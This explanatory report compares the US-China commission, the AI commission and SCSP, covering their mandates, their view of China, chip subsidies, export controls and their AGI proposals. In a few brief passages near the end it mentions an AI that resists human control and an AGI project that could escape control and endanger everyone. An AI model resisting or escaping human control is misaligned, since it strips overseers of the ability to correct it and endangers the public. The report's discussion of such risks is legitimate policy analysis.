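# The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence compared

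## The three bodies, their mandates and their view of China

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) are expert panels that the US Congress set up to advise it. The USCC, or China commission, was created in 2000 with no end date and studies how trade with China affects American security. The NSCAI, or AI commission, worked from 2018 to 2021 and studied how the United States should approach AI for its defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the AI commission. When it closed, he founded a private non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to continue its work. All three bodies have told the US government that it is in a contest with China over AI and must do more to win.

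Some terms recur in their recommendations. Compute is the processing power, mostly from advanced chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. Export controls are rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Here the goods are mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an export licence unless the applicant shows a reason to grant it; a "policy of denial" is stricter. A DX rating is the highest US defence priority rating, and suppliers must fill orders that carry it before others. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the learned parameters, so anyone can download, run and adapt it. The China commission defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2024 as AI that equals or exceeds human ability across all cognitive domains, though other bodies define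 it differently.

### What an advisory commission can do

An advisory commission can hold hearings, commission research and send Congress a report with recommendations. It cannot regulate anyone or pay for the programmes it proposes. Congress or the president has to act on its advice, and often neither does. In the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), Jacob Straus and Karen Shanton count more than 170 such bodies since 1989 and give the usual arguments for them: they gather expertise that Congress lacks, and a bipartisan panel can make an awkward finding easier to accept. Critics say that commissions are expensive, that legislators use them to avoid hard decisions, and that decision-makers mostly ignore the results.

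Straus and Shanton count only temporary bodies as congressional commissions, so the AI commission fits their definition and the China commission strictly does not. They add that no law defines the term. The difference in lifespan matters more than the label, because a permanent panel can repeat a recommendation every year until somebody takes it up, while a temporary one has to get its ideas into law before it expires.

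### The China commission

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 October 2000 through that year's defense authorization act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and often carries other measures. The commission took over staff and offices from an earlier panel on the trade deficit. Its purpose, according to the statute reproduced in the commission's *Charter*, is to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on what the trade and economic relationship with China means for national security.

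The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has 12 members. The leaders of the two parties in the House and the Senate choose three each, so each party fills six seats whoever holds the majority, and the president fills none. Members serve terms of about two years, which the leaders can renew. They hold security clearances, and the commission may ask the Pentagon, the CIA and any other federal agency for information. It must send Congress a report by 1 December each year, in a public and a classified version. The statute authorises "such sums as may be necessary" to fund the commission every year, with no end date.

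The statute also lists eleven subjects that every report must cover, including China's part in weapons proliferation, its military plans, its cyber operations, its currency management and the safety of its food exports. AI is not on the list, but it is covered under related subjects, such as the transfer of advanced technology and the adequacy of American export controls. The table of contents of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists ten chapters, of which one deals with China's bid to control AI technology from chips to models and another with data. Other chapters cover India, Latin America, undersea warfare, commodity markets, Taiwan and Hong Kong.

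### The AI commission

Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its task, as quoted in the preface to its *Final Report*, was to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related technologies to meet the country's security and defence needs. Congress told it to examine nine subjects, including competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards.

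The commission had 15 members, who served for as long as it existed. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, the chairs and ranking members of six congressional committees chose 12 of them, the defense secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one. Schmidt was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included the chief executives of Oracle and Amazon Web Services, research and AI heads from Microsoft and Google, and the head of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm. *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission* (Edwards, 2018) reported that the commission's first-year budget was $10 million.

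In January 2019, *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019), from the defence news site C4ISRNET, reported that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's first report was due that February and that the commission would close in October 2020. The commissioners delivered the first report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and the final report on 1 March 2021. They continued until October 2021 and spent the last months pressing officials to carry out their advice. They had begun making recommendations before the final report, and along with their arguments they supplied draft executive orders and draft bills that Congress could adopt as written.

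Congress did not name China when it set up the AI commission, but the final report mentions it more than 600 times, by the journalist Katrina Northrop's count in *The Bridge Builder* (2022), her profile of Schmidt for The Wire China. Paul Lekas, a former staff member, told her that the whole report was in some ways framed around China. The China commission came to AI through its work on China, so it asks first what Beijing is doing and how to hinder or answer it. The AI commission, which started with AI, saw the Chinese challenge as a reason to hurry, but it asked first what the United States lacked: skilled staff, chip factories, research money and a White House council to direct it all.

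### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The AI commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt launched SCSP, with Ylli Bajraktari, who had been the commission's executive director, as its chief executive. More than a dozen of the commission's staff moved too. Work joined the board with Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission. In its launch announcement, the Special Competitive Studies Project (2021) said it was modelled on the Special Studies Project, which Nelson Rockefeller started in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. That project gathered prominent thinkers to plan for the Cold War. Kissinger endorsed the new version. Bajraktari said that Schmidt and Kissinger liked the old project's "focus on a competitor", according to *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*, an April 2024 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project,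 a watchdog group.

SCSP has no legal mandate. No statute sets its subject, no elected official appoints its board, and it has no duty to report to Congress or right to information from federal agencies. Its only funder is the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, of which it is formally a programme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had sued the AI commission, called SCSP a "privatized version" of that commission. The description is accurate for staff, leadership and subject, but SCSP did not inherit the commission's official standing or the disclosure rules that came with it.

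### Who leads, and what is at stake

In their 2021 *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduces the final report, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". They took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, which implies that they still thought the United States was ahead overall. Their main worry was that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete. They also described a contest of values, and treated China's use of AI for surveillance and repression as a warning of what the technology could do for authoritarian governments elsewhere.

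The China commission's language is more about catching a rival that Americans underrate. In 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. In May 2025 one of its members, Mike Kuiken, said of the Chinese at a think-tank event, "I think they’re doing better than we think they are". He pointed to sudden progress by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and said he assumed that China's best work was still "behind the curtain", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Kuiken was one commissioner recommending a cautious assumption, not presenting evidence of hidden Chinese systems.

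The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) addressed its advice to the Trump administration that took office in January 2025. In the covering letter to *Seizing the Tech Future*, SCSP's chief executive called American strengths "commanding" but described China as a nation "with the intent and capability to disrupt American strategic leadership". The letter grouped China with Russia, Iran and North Korea as increasingly assertive powers, and presented victory in AI as the way to make the 21st century an American one. The chief executive also asked whether the government was ready for artificial general intelligence.

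Jeffrey Ding, a researcher then at Stanford who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, disputed the premise. He told Northrop in 2022 that he saw "an enduring lead" for the United States and an incentive to exaggerate what China could do. Events since then bear on his claim about the lead, but the incentive to exaggerate concerns the bodies themselves. It is strongest for SCSP, whose founder liked the Rockefeller model because it had a competitor at its centre. The China commission depends less on the AI race, since it would still have plenty to report if the American lead were secure.

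Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council objected to the word "race". He argued that runners in a race are heading for the same place, so it makes little sense to condemn what China does with AI and also claim to be racing it. Bajraktari replied that two of the final report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible and ethical use, and that the competition was ultimately about values. His answer shows that the commissioners had different goals from China's, but not how much of a programme built for speed they would keep if it conflicted with those values.

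### Complaints about secrecy and conflicts of interest

The AI commission met in private for its first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) counted five meetings of the full commission between March 2019 and January 2020, none of them open to the public, and more than 100 briefings. EPIC had first requested records in February 2019, and it sued in September. The government argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to the commission. Judge Trevor McFadden (2019) refused to dismiss the claim that December in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2020 he ruled that the commission was also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a law on outside advisers to government, and ordered it to announce its meetings and open them to the public. The two sides settled in July 2021, according to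 Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

The commissioners, by contrast, described a commitment to transparency in their final report. They listed five public sessions with about 15 hours of streamed deliberation, more than 2,500 released pages, and 700 pages of drafts put out for comment. These figures do not contradict EPIC's complaint, because none of the public sessions took place in the first year and EPIC describes the later ones as meetings that the law required. The China commission has avoided this dispute because its statute explicitly subjects it to the advisory committee rules, although it was exempt until 2005.

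The other main complaint was about Schmidt's investments. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, which was recommending large federal spending on AI. His official biography did not mention them. Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, called this "absolutely a conflict of interest", though technically legal. CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any rule. His spokesperson said he had complied with all of them, and people close to him said he had disclosed the holdings in a confidential government filing. The records that EPIC obtained show a 38-page ethics form. Shaub objected that the public could not see what was in it, and said Schmidt could have published the form or stopped investing in AI while he was chair. A spokesperson for SCSP told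 Northrop that the commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies and would recuse themselves if they saw a conflict.

The Tech Transparency Project reported that in 2019 a Schmidt foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group with many AI holdings. That autumn an employee of Schmidt's private venture, Schmidt Futures, asked commission staff to suggest people he might meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China, and a research director agreed to help. The project argued that this could breach the rules on the use of government staff. SCSP declined to comment and Schmidt Futures did not respond. Schmidt's American AI investments stood to gain from the commission's advice, while a harder line on Chinese technology could only hurt the Hillhouse stake. Together, these investments make a better case for public disclosure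 than for the theory that Schmidt played up the threat from China to enrich himself.

The conflict-of-interest complaint at the China commission concerned Jacob Helberg, a member from 2022 to 2024 who also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the US military and intelligence agencies. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US military spending, called his dual role "a clear conflict-of-interest" in The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024). Other experts saw no legal bar to it. Helberg's biography on the commission's website opened with the Palantir job, but no one mentioned the company at a February 2024 hearing where he attacked TikTok. Neither the commission nor Palantir answered The Intercept's questions. Helberg later became an under secretary of state and planned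 to keep stakes in dozens of firms, including OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025).

Kuiken, the China commission's vice chair for its 2026 report, also advises SCSP and sits on an advisory council of the AI developer Anthropic. He previously spent more than two decades on Senate staff. The commission discloses both advisory roles in *Mike Kuiken, Vice Chair, 2026 Report Cycle*. Sharing one adviser does not mean the two bodies hold the same views, but when they make the same recommendation, their judgements are not wholly independent.

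## The AI commission's plan for research money and chips, 2019 to 2023

The AI commission wanted the federal government to spend far more on AI research, bring advanced chip production back to the United States, and use export controls to slow China in the meantime. In their opening letter to the 2021 report, Schmidt and Work put the cost of the research at $40 billion, "a modest down payment on future breakthroughs", and the cost of reviving domestic chipmaking at perhaps $35 billion. They expected hundreds of billions more to follow, for secure networks, shared cloud computing and smart cities. Their precedent was the $10 billion that President Eisenhower and Congress committed to building the interstate highways in 1956, equivalent to $96 billion in 2021.

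### The research money

Most of the research money was for civilian agencies. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the action plan for the report's research chapter, took as its baseline the $1 billion or so that these agencies spent on AI research in fiscal year 2020. Congress was to double the sum every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. The report's own funding table, which Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) sorted by agency, starts with $2 billion in 2022 and has another $60 billion for the following years. That fits a path of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion dollars. (Strict doubling from 2020 would have got to $32 billion a year early.)

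The plan called for the Pentagon's AI research budget to grow from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion a year by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times (2021). The civilian and military targets add up to $40 billion, so the "down payment" looks like annual spending in the mid-2020s rather than a one-off sum.

The civilian money would go to the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health, NASA, the standards agency NIST and a new body, the National Technology Foundation. The commissioners thought the government had no civilian agency for the costly stage between basic science and a finished product. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for such work only for military purposes. The new foundation would fund applied research, build test facilities and run prize competitions. It would also have a unit modelled on DARPA, where independent programme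 managers could fund risky proposals. Its budget would rise to $20 billion a year by 2026, and the commissioners did not want Congress to take that money from existing agencies.

| Item in the commission's funding table | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Civilian AI research, all agencies | 62 |
| National Technology Foundation | 51 |
| Grants for chip factories | 15 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 5 |
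| Chip research, Department of Energy | 4.5 |
| Chip research, NSF | 2.5 |
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | 2 |
| 30 more AI research institutes | 0.6 |

The first two rows may overlap because the foundation was one of the agencies that would spend the civilian AI budget. Federal Budget IQ put the whole programme at more than $170 billion and called it "aspirational", given the limits on what Congress could spend.

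The commissioners expected the money to keep the United States ahead mainly by supporting researchers. Companies were hiring away professors and graduate students, which weakened the universities that train the next generation of researchers. Fellowships and long grants would keep some of those professors and students in academia. One proposed award would give up to 100 researchers about $5.5 million each over five years, without requiring specific results. Shared computing power and data would let people outside the largest companies work on advanced systems. The commissioners also named subjects that private investors might neglect, such as testing AI systems, defending them against attack, protecting privacy and, in one entry, "more general AI".

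The commission wanted the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defined this as having a force with basic digital literacy and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. To get there, defence leaders would set readiness goals and design a joint network by the end of 2021, speed up purchasing, and give up weapons ill suited to warfare with AI. The definition has no numerical threshold, and the commission left the Pentagon to devise the measures, so nobody could say in 2025 whether the military had met the goal.

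### Staying two generations ahead

Chipmakers count progress in generations, or nodes, which they name in nanometres (16, 10, 7, 5, 3 and so on). The number once described the size of a feature on the chip but is now only a label. Each new node fits more transistors into the same area, so a chip can do more work for the same power. A new node arrives every two or three years, so a two-generation lead is roughly four to six years. If the best Chinese plant can make 7-nanometre chips, a rival must be making 3-nanometre chips to have that lead.

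The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to have several domestic sources of the most advanced ones. The United States needed domestic sources because its lead in production depended on Taiwan. Schmidt and Work wrote that the United States no longer made the most sophisticated chips, and that the vast majority came from a plant "separated by just 110 miles of water" from China. The manufacturer, TSMC, has several plants, but its most advanced ones were all in Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore cut off American companies' supply even if their chip designs were two generations ahead of China's.

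To attract factories, the commission proposed a 40% tax credit for companies that invested in chipmaking in the United States. The credit would be refundable, so the government would pay it even to companies that owed no tax. Direct grants would add $15 billion. The research money in the table, about $14 billion, was for later generations of chips. Part of it would pay for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities could share expensive equipment, and part for advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit.

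### Controls on chipmaking machines

The commission also wanted to widen the gap by using export controls to slow China. It thought that controls on AI algorithms would fail because the algorithms were already widespread, and that sweeping controls on general-purpose chips would seriously harm American industry. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021) therefore focused on the machines that make chips. China was the world's largest importer of these machines, with 29% of global imports between 2014 and 2018, and none of their largest or most advanced manufacturers was Chinese.

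The main targets were lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines could mass-produce chips at 5 nanometres. An older type, argon fluoride immersion, was the only other type that could mass-produce chips at 28 nanometres or below, and its best versions could go below 16. China would struggle to build a leading-edge industry without EUV machines, and would also have trouble repairing its existing plants if it could not get immersion machines and their parts.

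The United States could not restrict sales of the machines alone, since they came from the Netherlands and Japan. The commission wanted all three governments to apply a presumption of denial to sales to China. It knew this would cost allied companies money, and argued that the factory subsidies could offset some of the loss because new American plants would also order machines. In 2019, the US government had already pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and the contract expired before ASML delivered the machine.

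For high-end AI chips, the commission asked for much less. It wanted American sellers to certify that Chinese buyers would not use the chips for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and to report their sales every quarter. A draft executive order set out the principle behind these proposals, that controls should aim at choke points, take account of how long China would need to develop its own substitute, and have the support of allies who make the same product. The controls were meant to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks".

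### What Congress enacted

Congress adopted some of the advice before the final report was published. According to a later NSCAI memo, the commission recommended in early 2020 a pilot for a National AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power and data for academics. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 set up a task force to plan the resource, created a White House office to coordinate AI research and gave the AI research institutes a basis in law. The following year's act required the Pentagon to set performance objectives for AI and digital readiness, much as the commission had recommended.

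NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* noted that the president's budget already aimed to double civilian AI research by 2022. The commission proposed to keep doubling it for years afterwards, but Congress never agreed to that. In fiscal year 2025 the government spent about $3.3 billion on civilian AI research, against a target of $16 billion for that year, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

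Congress did not create the commission's proposed National Technology Foundation either. The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, gave the NSF a technology directorate and authorised $20 billion for it over five years. The commission had wanted the foundation to spend that much in a single year. Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young had proposed such a directorate in their Endless Frontier Act in May 2020, before the commission's report came out.

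An authorisation is only permission to spend, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The 2022 act appropriated about $52.7 billion, nearly all of it for chips, but most of its research budgets were only authorisations. For fiscal year 2024, the act authorised more than $15 billion for the NSF, and Congress then appropriated about $9 billion.

The shortfall partly tests the commission's reasoning. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, by CSIS's figure, and American companies built the leading models without the $32 billion. The country evidently did not need federal money on that scale to stay ahead in the short run. But the field also became as concentrated as Schmidt and Work had feared when they wrote that only a few big companies might be able to afford the largest breakthroughs. CSIS argues that public and private research are complements, because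 companies have little reason to pay for early work whose benefits go mostly to others, including work on security, privacy and how models reach their results. On that view, the harm from the shortfall would appear later and in areas other than building leading models.

### Chips: the commission and the bills before it

Congress provided more money for chip manufacturing than the commission had asked for, but a smaller tax credit. *National Action Plan for Advanced Compute & Microelectronics* (Maykish, Tobin and colleagues, 2023), SCSP's plan for the sector, gives the act's main sums as $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research. The commission's table had $15 billion for manufacturing incentives. The tax credit was 25% instead of 40%, applied to investments through the end of 2026, and left out companies that only design chips. ITIF (2024), a technology policy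 think tank, wanted Congress to extend the credit to those companies.

The commission probably deserves little credit for this. In January 2017 a presidential science panel had urged the government to defend the American lead in chips against China, according to Fortune's *Why China Poses a Threat to the U.S. Semiconductor Market* (2017). The *CHIPS for America Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2020, already included an investment tax credit for chipmaking that started at 40%, the rate the commission later recommended. Congress put the bill's grant programme, without money, into the defense authorization act that became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report. That act also provided for the semiconductor centre and the packaging programme. Congress still had to fund them, and by the time CSIS's *The Pillars Necessary for a Strong Domestic Semiconductor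 Industry* described the competing House and Senate bills, both called for $52 billion.

The commission argued for funding an existing but unfunded programme and gave legislators a national security reason to do it. Its report probably helped, since it came from a bipartisan panel that included several technology executives, but the grants and the credit both had sponsors before it appeared. The two-generation goal was more distinctively the commission's own, but Congress did not write it into the law. The commission had also wanted a national strategy for chip research within 270 days, and the National Science and Technology Council published one, the *National Strategy on Microelectronics Research* (2024), in March 2024.

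### The controls of October 2022

The commission's influence is easier to see in export policy. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chipmaking machines and the most advanced AI chips. It applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned plants that made logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, had worked on technology and national security in the White House from 2021 until that summer. So had Saif Khan, whose research on chip supply chains the commission cited for its choice of machines. They could have carried the commission's ideas into the policy, though officials were already using export controls against Chinese chip companies. The Commerce Department had put Huawei's chip designer, HiSilicon, on its trade blacklist in 2019 and added SMIC in December 2020, as CSPC's *The Race for Semiconductor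 Supremacy* (2021) recounts.

The new rules also departed from the commission's advice. The commission had proposed certificates and quarterly reports for AI chips, but the government required licences and in practice cut off Nvidia's best products. The United States also acted before its allies Japan and the Netherlands, which brought in their own controls on machines during 2023. For several months, American toolmakers therefore faced restrictions that their foreign competitors did not, which the draft executive order had warned against.

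The chip restrictions initially allowed Nvidia to sell Chinese customers slightly slower chips that, in the Commerce Department's words, offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as The Republic of Agora (2025) reports. The department widened the rules in October 2023 to cover these chips. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, raises a different objection to the controls on chipmaking machines, arguing that they encourage China to develop its own tools and buy from third countries, which eventually weakens American technology leadership. The commission had seen this risk, so it wanted officials to estimate how long a Chinese substitute would take. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends largely on that estimate, because the lost sales would secure a long lead if a substitute took ten years but would mostly fund a competitor if it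 took three.

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made on immersion machines, the older type that the commission had wanted to restrict in 2021. TSMC was by then making 3-nanometre chips, still two generations ahead going by node names. That lead was Taiwan's, however, and TSMC had just postponed production at its first advanced plant in Arizona until 2025.

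### The China commission over the same years

The China commission treated AI and chips in this period as part of a wider problem of American technology and money reaching China. Its 2019 report used AI as one of the main cases in a section on military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. In 2021 it asked Congress to create a power to screen American companies that move critical production to China, including their investments there. The following year it proposed a federal office to oversee supply chain security. These recommendations were mostly about reducing dependence on China and limiting what reached it, and they included nothing comparable to the AI commission's $32 billion research budget or its two-generation goal. The AI commission also wanted closer screening of Chinese investment in American technology companies, whereas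 the China commission wanted to monitor American investment going to China.

### SCSP's plan of November 2023

By the time SCSP returned to the subject, factory subsidies and export controls were already in place. Maykish and colleagues left both aside and asked what would come after current chipmaking methods. For decades the industry had followed Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. They expected that progress to reach its limits within 15 years, and costs were already climbing. A plant for 2-nanometre chips could cost more than $30 billion, close to the total that Schmidt and Work had suggested two years earlier for reviving American production.

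SCSP therefore wanted the government to back other kinds of computing. Its national "moonshots" included a quantum computer with a million qubits by 2028, chips that use a thousand to a million times less energy, and superconducting electronics. The National Semiconductor Technology Center, which the commission had wanted to fund, would run DARPA-style programmes, and its investment fund would back young companies with unusual designs. But Belfer Center (2024) reported that many people in the field considered the act's $11 billion for research "a drop in the bucket".

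SCSP's plan, like the commission's, relied on public research and allies, but it defined a lead differently. A two-generation lead in chips assumes that both countries are developing the same technology, so China can measure how far behind it is. SCSP wanted the United States to be first with new methods that, if they succeeded, would make China's investment in existing ones worth less. The potential gain was larger but less certain, because none of the new methods had yet replaced ordinary chips for training AI.

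SCSP also worried about older chips, which the commission's two-generation goal did not cover. Chinese companies planned to add nearly as much capacity to make them over five years as the rest of the world combined. Maykish and colleagues warned that these chips could undercut American and allied manufacturers and bring hidden vulnerabilities into power grids and other critical infrastructure. They proposed labeling and certifying the chips used in such infrastructure, and working more closely with allies to make older chips outside China.

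## How each body treated artificial general intelligence, 2021 to 2025

In 2021 the AI commission saw artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a distant research goal. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the heads of leading AI companies began to talk about AGI arriving within years. By November 2024 the China commission wanted Congress to fund a race to build AGI, and two months later SCSP asked for several AGI projects at once.

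### A distant goal in 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) has one paragraph on AGI, headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", in a background chapter on the state of the technology. The commissioners wrote that humans learn without labelled examples, carry skills from one task to another and reason with a great deal of common sense, while AI had so far been good only at narrow tasks. They used "AGI" loosely, as some researchers' name for the goal of overcoming this limit, and gave no test for having reached it. They also left open whether reaching it would take a few specific breakthroughs or a gradual widening of skills.

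The draft described these breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed". It said the United States "should not shy away" from studying more human-like systems and working towards them in the long term. The paragraph does not mention China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence put the paragraph under the same heading, with the same opening sentence, in the final version of the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*.

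The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended public funding for research into "more general AI", but it did not propose a national AGI programme with a budget or a deadline. Its view of the technology gave it little reason to. Its *Final Report Executive Summary* says that AI "is not a single technology breakthrough" and that the contest over it "is not like the space race to the moon". If there is no one machine to build first, it makes more sense to spread money across researchers, chips and training, as the commission proposed.

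The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's safety advice covered AI that government agencies were preparing to buy. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the testing chapter of its report, covers systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, are open to attack or show unwanted bias. The commissioners wanted more federal research on making AI robust and on understanding how it reaches its results. They asked the Pentagon to develop new ways of testing, and the standards agency NIST to supply the measures. They also recommended that agencies monitor systems in use, design them so that one failing part did limited damage, and review the riskiest ones before relying on them.

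Much of this would also be useful for AGI, but the commission assumed that each system would have a narrow task. It suggested labelling each system with the task its makers had designed and tested it for, and testing it again before using it for anything else. A system that can do any intellectual task could not be labelled this way. The chapter's five challenges also do not include an AI that resists human control, which worries most critics of an AGI race.

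### The China commission's Manhattan Project

All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human ability in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system as good as a typical professional at everything would meet the first standard but not the second, so officials running the program could not tell from the definition when they had finished.

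Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Agencies normally depend on yearly appropriations, and a longer commitment would make it easier for a company to build a data centre for the government.

The defense secretary would also give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". American suppliers generally have to accept rated orders, and they pass the rating on to their own suppliers. A manufacturer of electrical transformers with a DX order for an AGI data centre would have to fill it before orders from commercial customers, such as utilities, and before military orders with the lower DO rating. The rating determines only the order in which suppliers fill orders. It brings no money or extra capacity, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology,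 took it to mean "top funding and resources". It would also do little about the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan, where American priority ratings have no legal force.

The commission's recommendation for an AGI project sets a goal and includes two procurement tools, but it doesn't specify a sum of money, a lead agency or any safety conditions. The commission was more specific elsewhere in the same list, where it proposed a task force on export controls that would report to the national security advisor, have its own budget and staff, and draw members from five named departments and the intelligence agencies.

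Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, and Mike Kuiken, who had suggested the idea to his fellow commissioners, explained the commission's AGI proposal to Axios in February 2025. Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as contracts with industry too. Industry did build much of both, but the Army directed the Manhattan Project and owned its plants, and the commission did not propose that the government direct the AGI work or own its facilities.

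Kuiken told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had moved ahead. Schriver was asked whether a race to AGI called for more regulation. He thought the Trump administration was not "completely allergic" to rules as the field developed, and said complacency would worry him more.

### SCSP's several moonshots

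Ylli Bajraktari, chief executive of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), had been executive director of the AI commission when its draft described AGI as decades away. In September 2024 he published "The Artificial General Intelligence Presidency Is Coming" in *Foreign Policy*. In January 2025, SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* stated its objective as American "domination of the AGI Presidency".

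*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo that the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) also issued as a paper, uses a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead of its own definition. The scale rates general systems from "emerging", the level of the early chatbots, up to "virtuoso" and "superhuman". SCSP expected the next level within the year and said the virtuoso level had not arrived. On such a scale, AGI comes in stages, and a country can be ahead at one and behind at the next. That fits poorly with the idea of a race that somebody wins, but SCSP kept that idea.

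It proposed parallel "moonshots", on the grounds that AGI "is not a pure hardware game", so several different attempts would be affordable and more likely to succeed. One would be a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, where agencies could use AGI for national security and builders could avoid slow civilian permits. The cluster would be managed like Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme to speed up Covid vaccines. For the other projects, the White House would set up a six-month steering committee like the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, in which leading scientists started work on radar and the atomic bomb. A small team of strategists under the vice president would follow the related contests in energy, networks and chips.

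| | China commission, November 2024 | SCSP, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | One | Several in parallel |
| Who runs it | Left to the executive branch | For the Washington cluster, a general under the president's AI "czar"; for the rest, a committee reporting to the president |
| Who pays | Congress, through multiyear contracts; no sum | New federal funding vehicles, and an infrastructure bank to attract private capital; no sum |
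| Claim on scarce supplies | DX rating | None |
| Protection against theft | None in this recommendation | Export controls, cybersecurity standards, rules for labs and model weights |
| Action against rival systems | None | Options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" them |
| Keeping AGI under human control | None | No specific terms |

SCSP had clearly thought more about who would do the work, but it was less convincing on cost. Several research teams with different ideas might be cheap, but a "world-class" cluster would be expensive because it is mostly hardware. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that the four largest American cloud and data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). To keep most of such a bill off the federal budget, SCSP proposed a bank that would offer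 cheap loans, guarantees and equity.

Its security proposals went well beyond the China commission's. The National Security Council would prepare attacks on AGI systems that other countries used against the United States, for example to design biological weapons or to run cyberattacks and propaganda without human help. The agencies that try to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would do the same for AGI. Export controls would cover source code, hardware designs and training data.

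SCSP also wanted international cooperation on AGI security, including joint research and shared standards, but did not say with whom or whether China would be included. It asked the government to decide two of the hardest questions without recommending answers: whether to restrict open models that a rival could turn into weapons, and how far the state should take over AGI development from companies. The second question is important for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project because the answer determines who owns the result.

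### Schmidt's case against a Manhattan Project

In March 2025, two months after the memo, Eric Schmidt published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI. They argued against an American Manhattan Project for AGI, which they said would depend on China not interfering while the United States built something that could give it lasting dominance or escape control and endanger everyone. They thought China would have good reason to stop the project first by hacking it, degrading its equipment or, in the worst case, bombing its data centres, which would be huge and hard to hide or defend.

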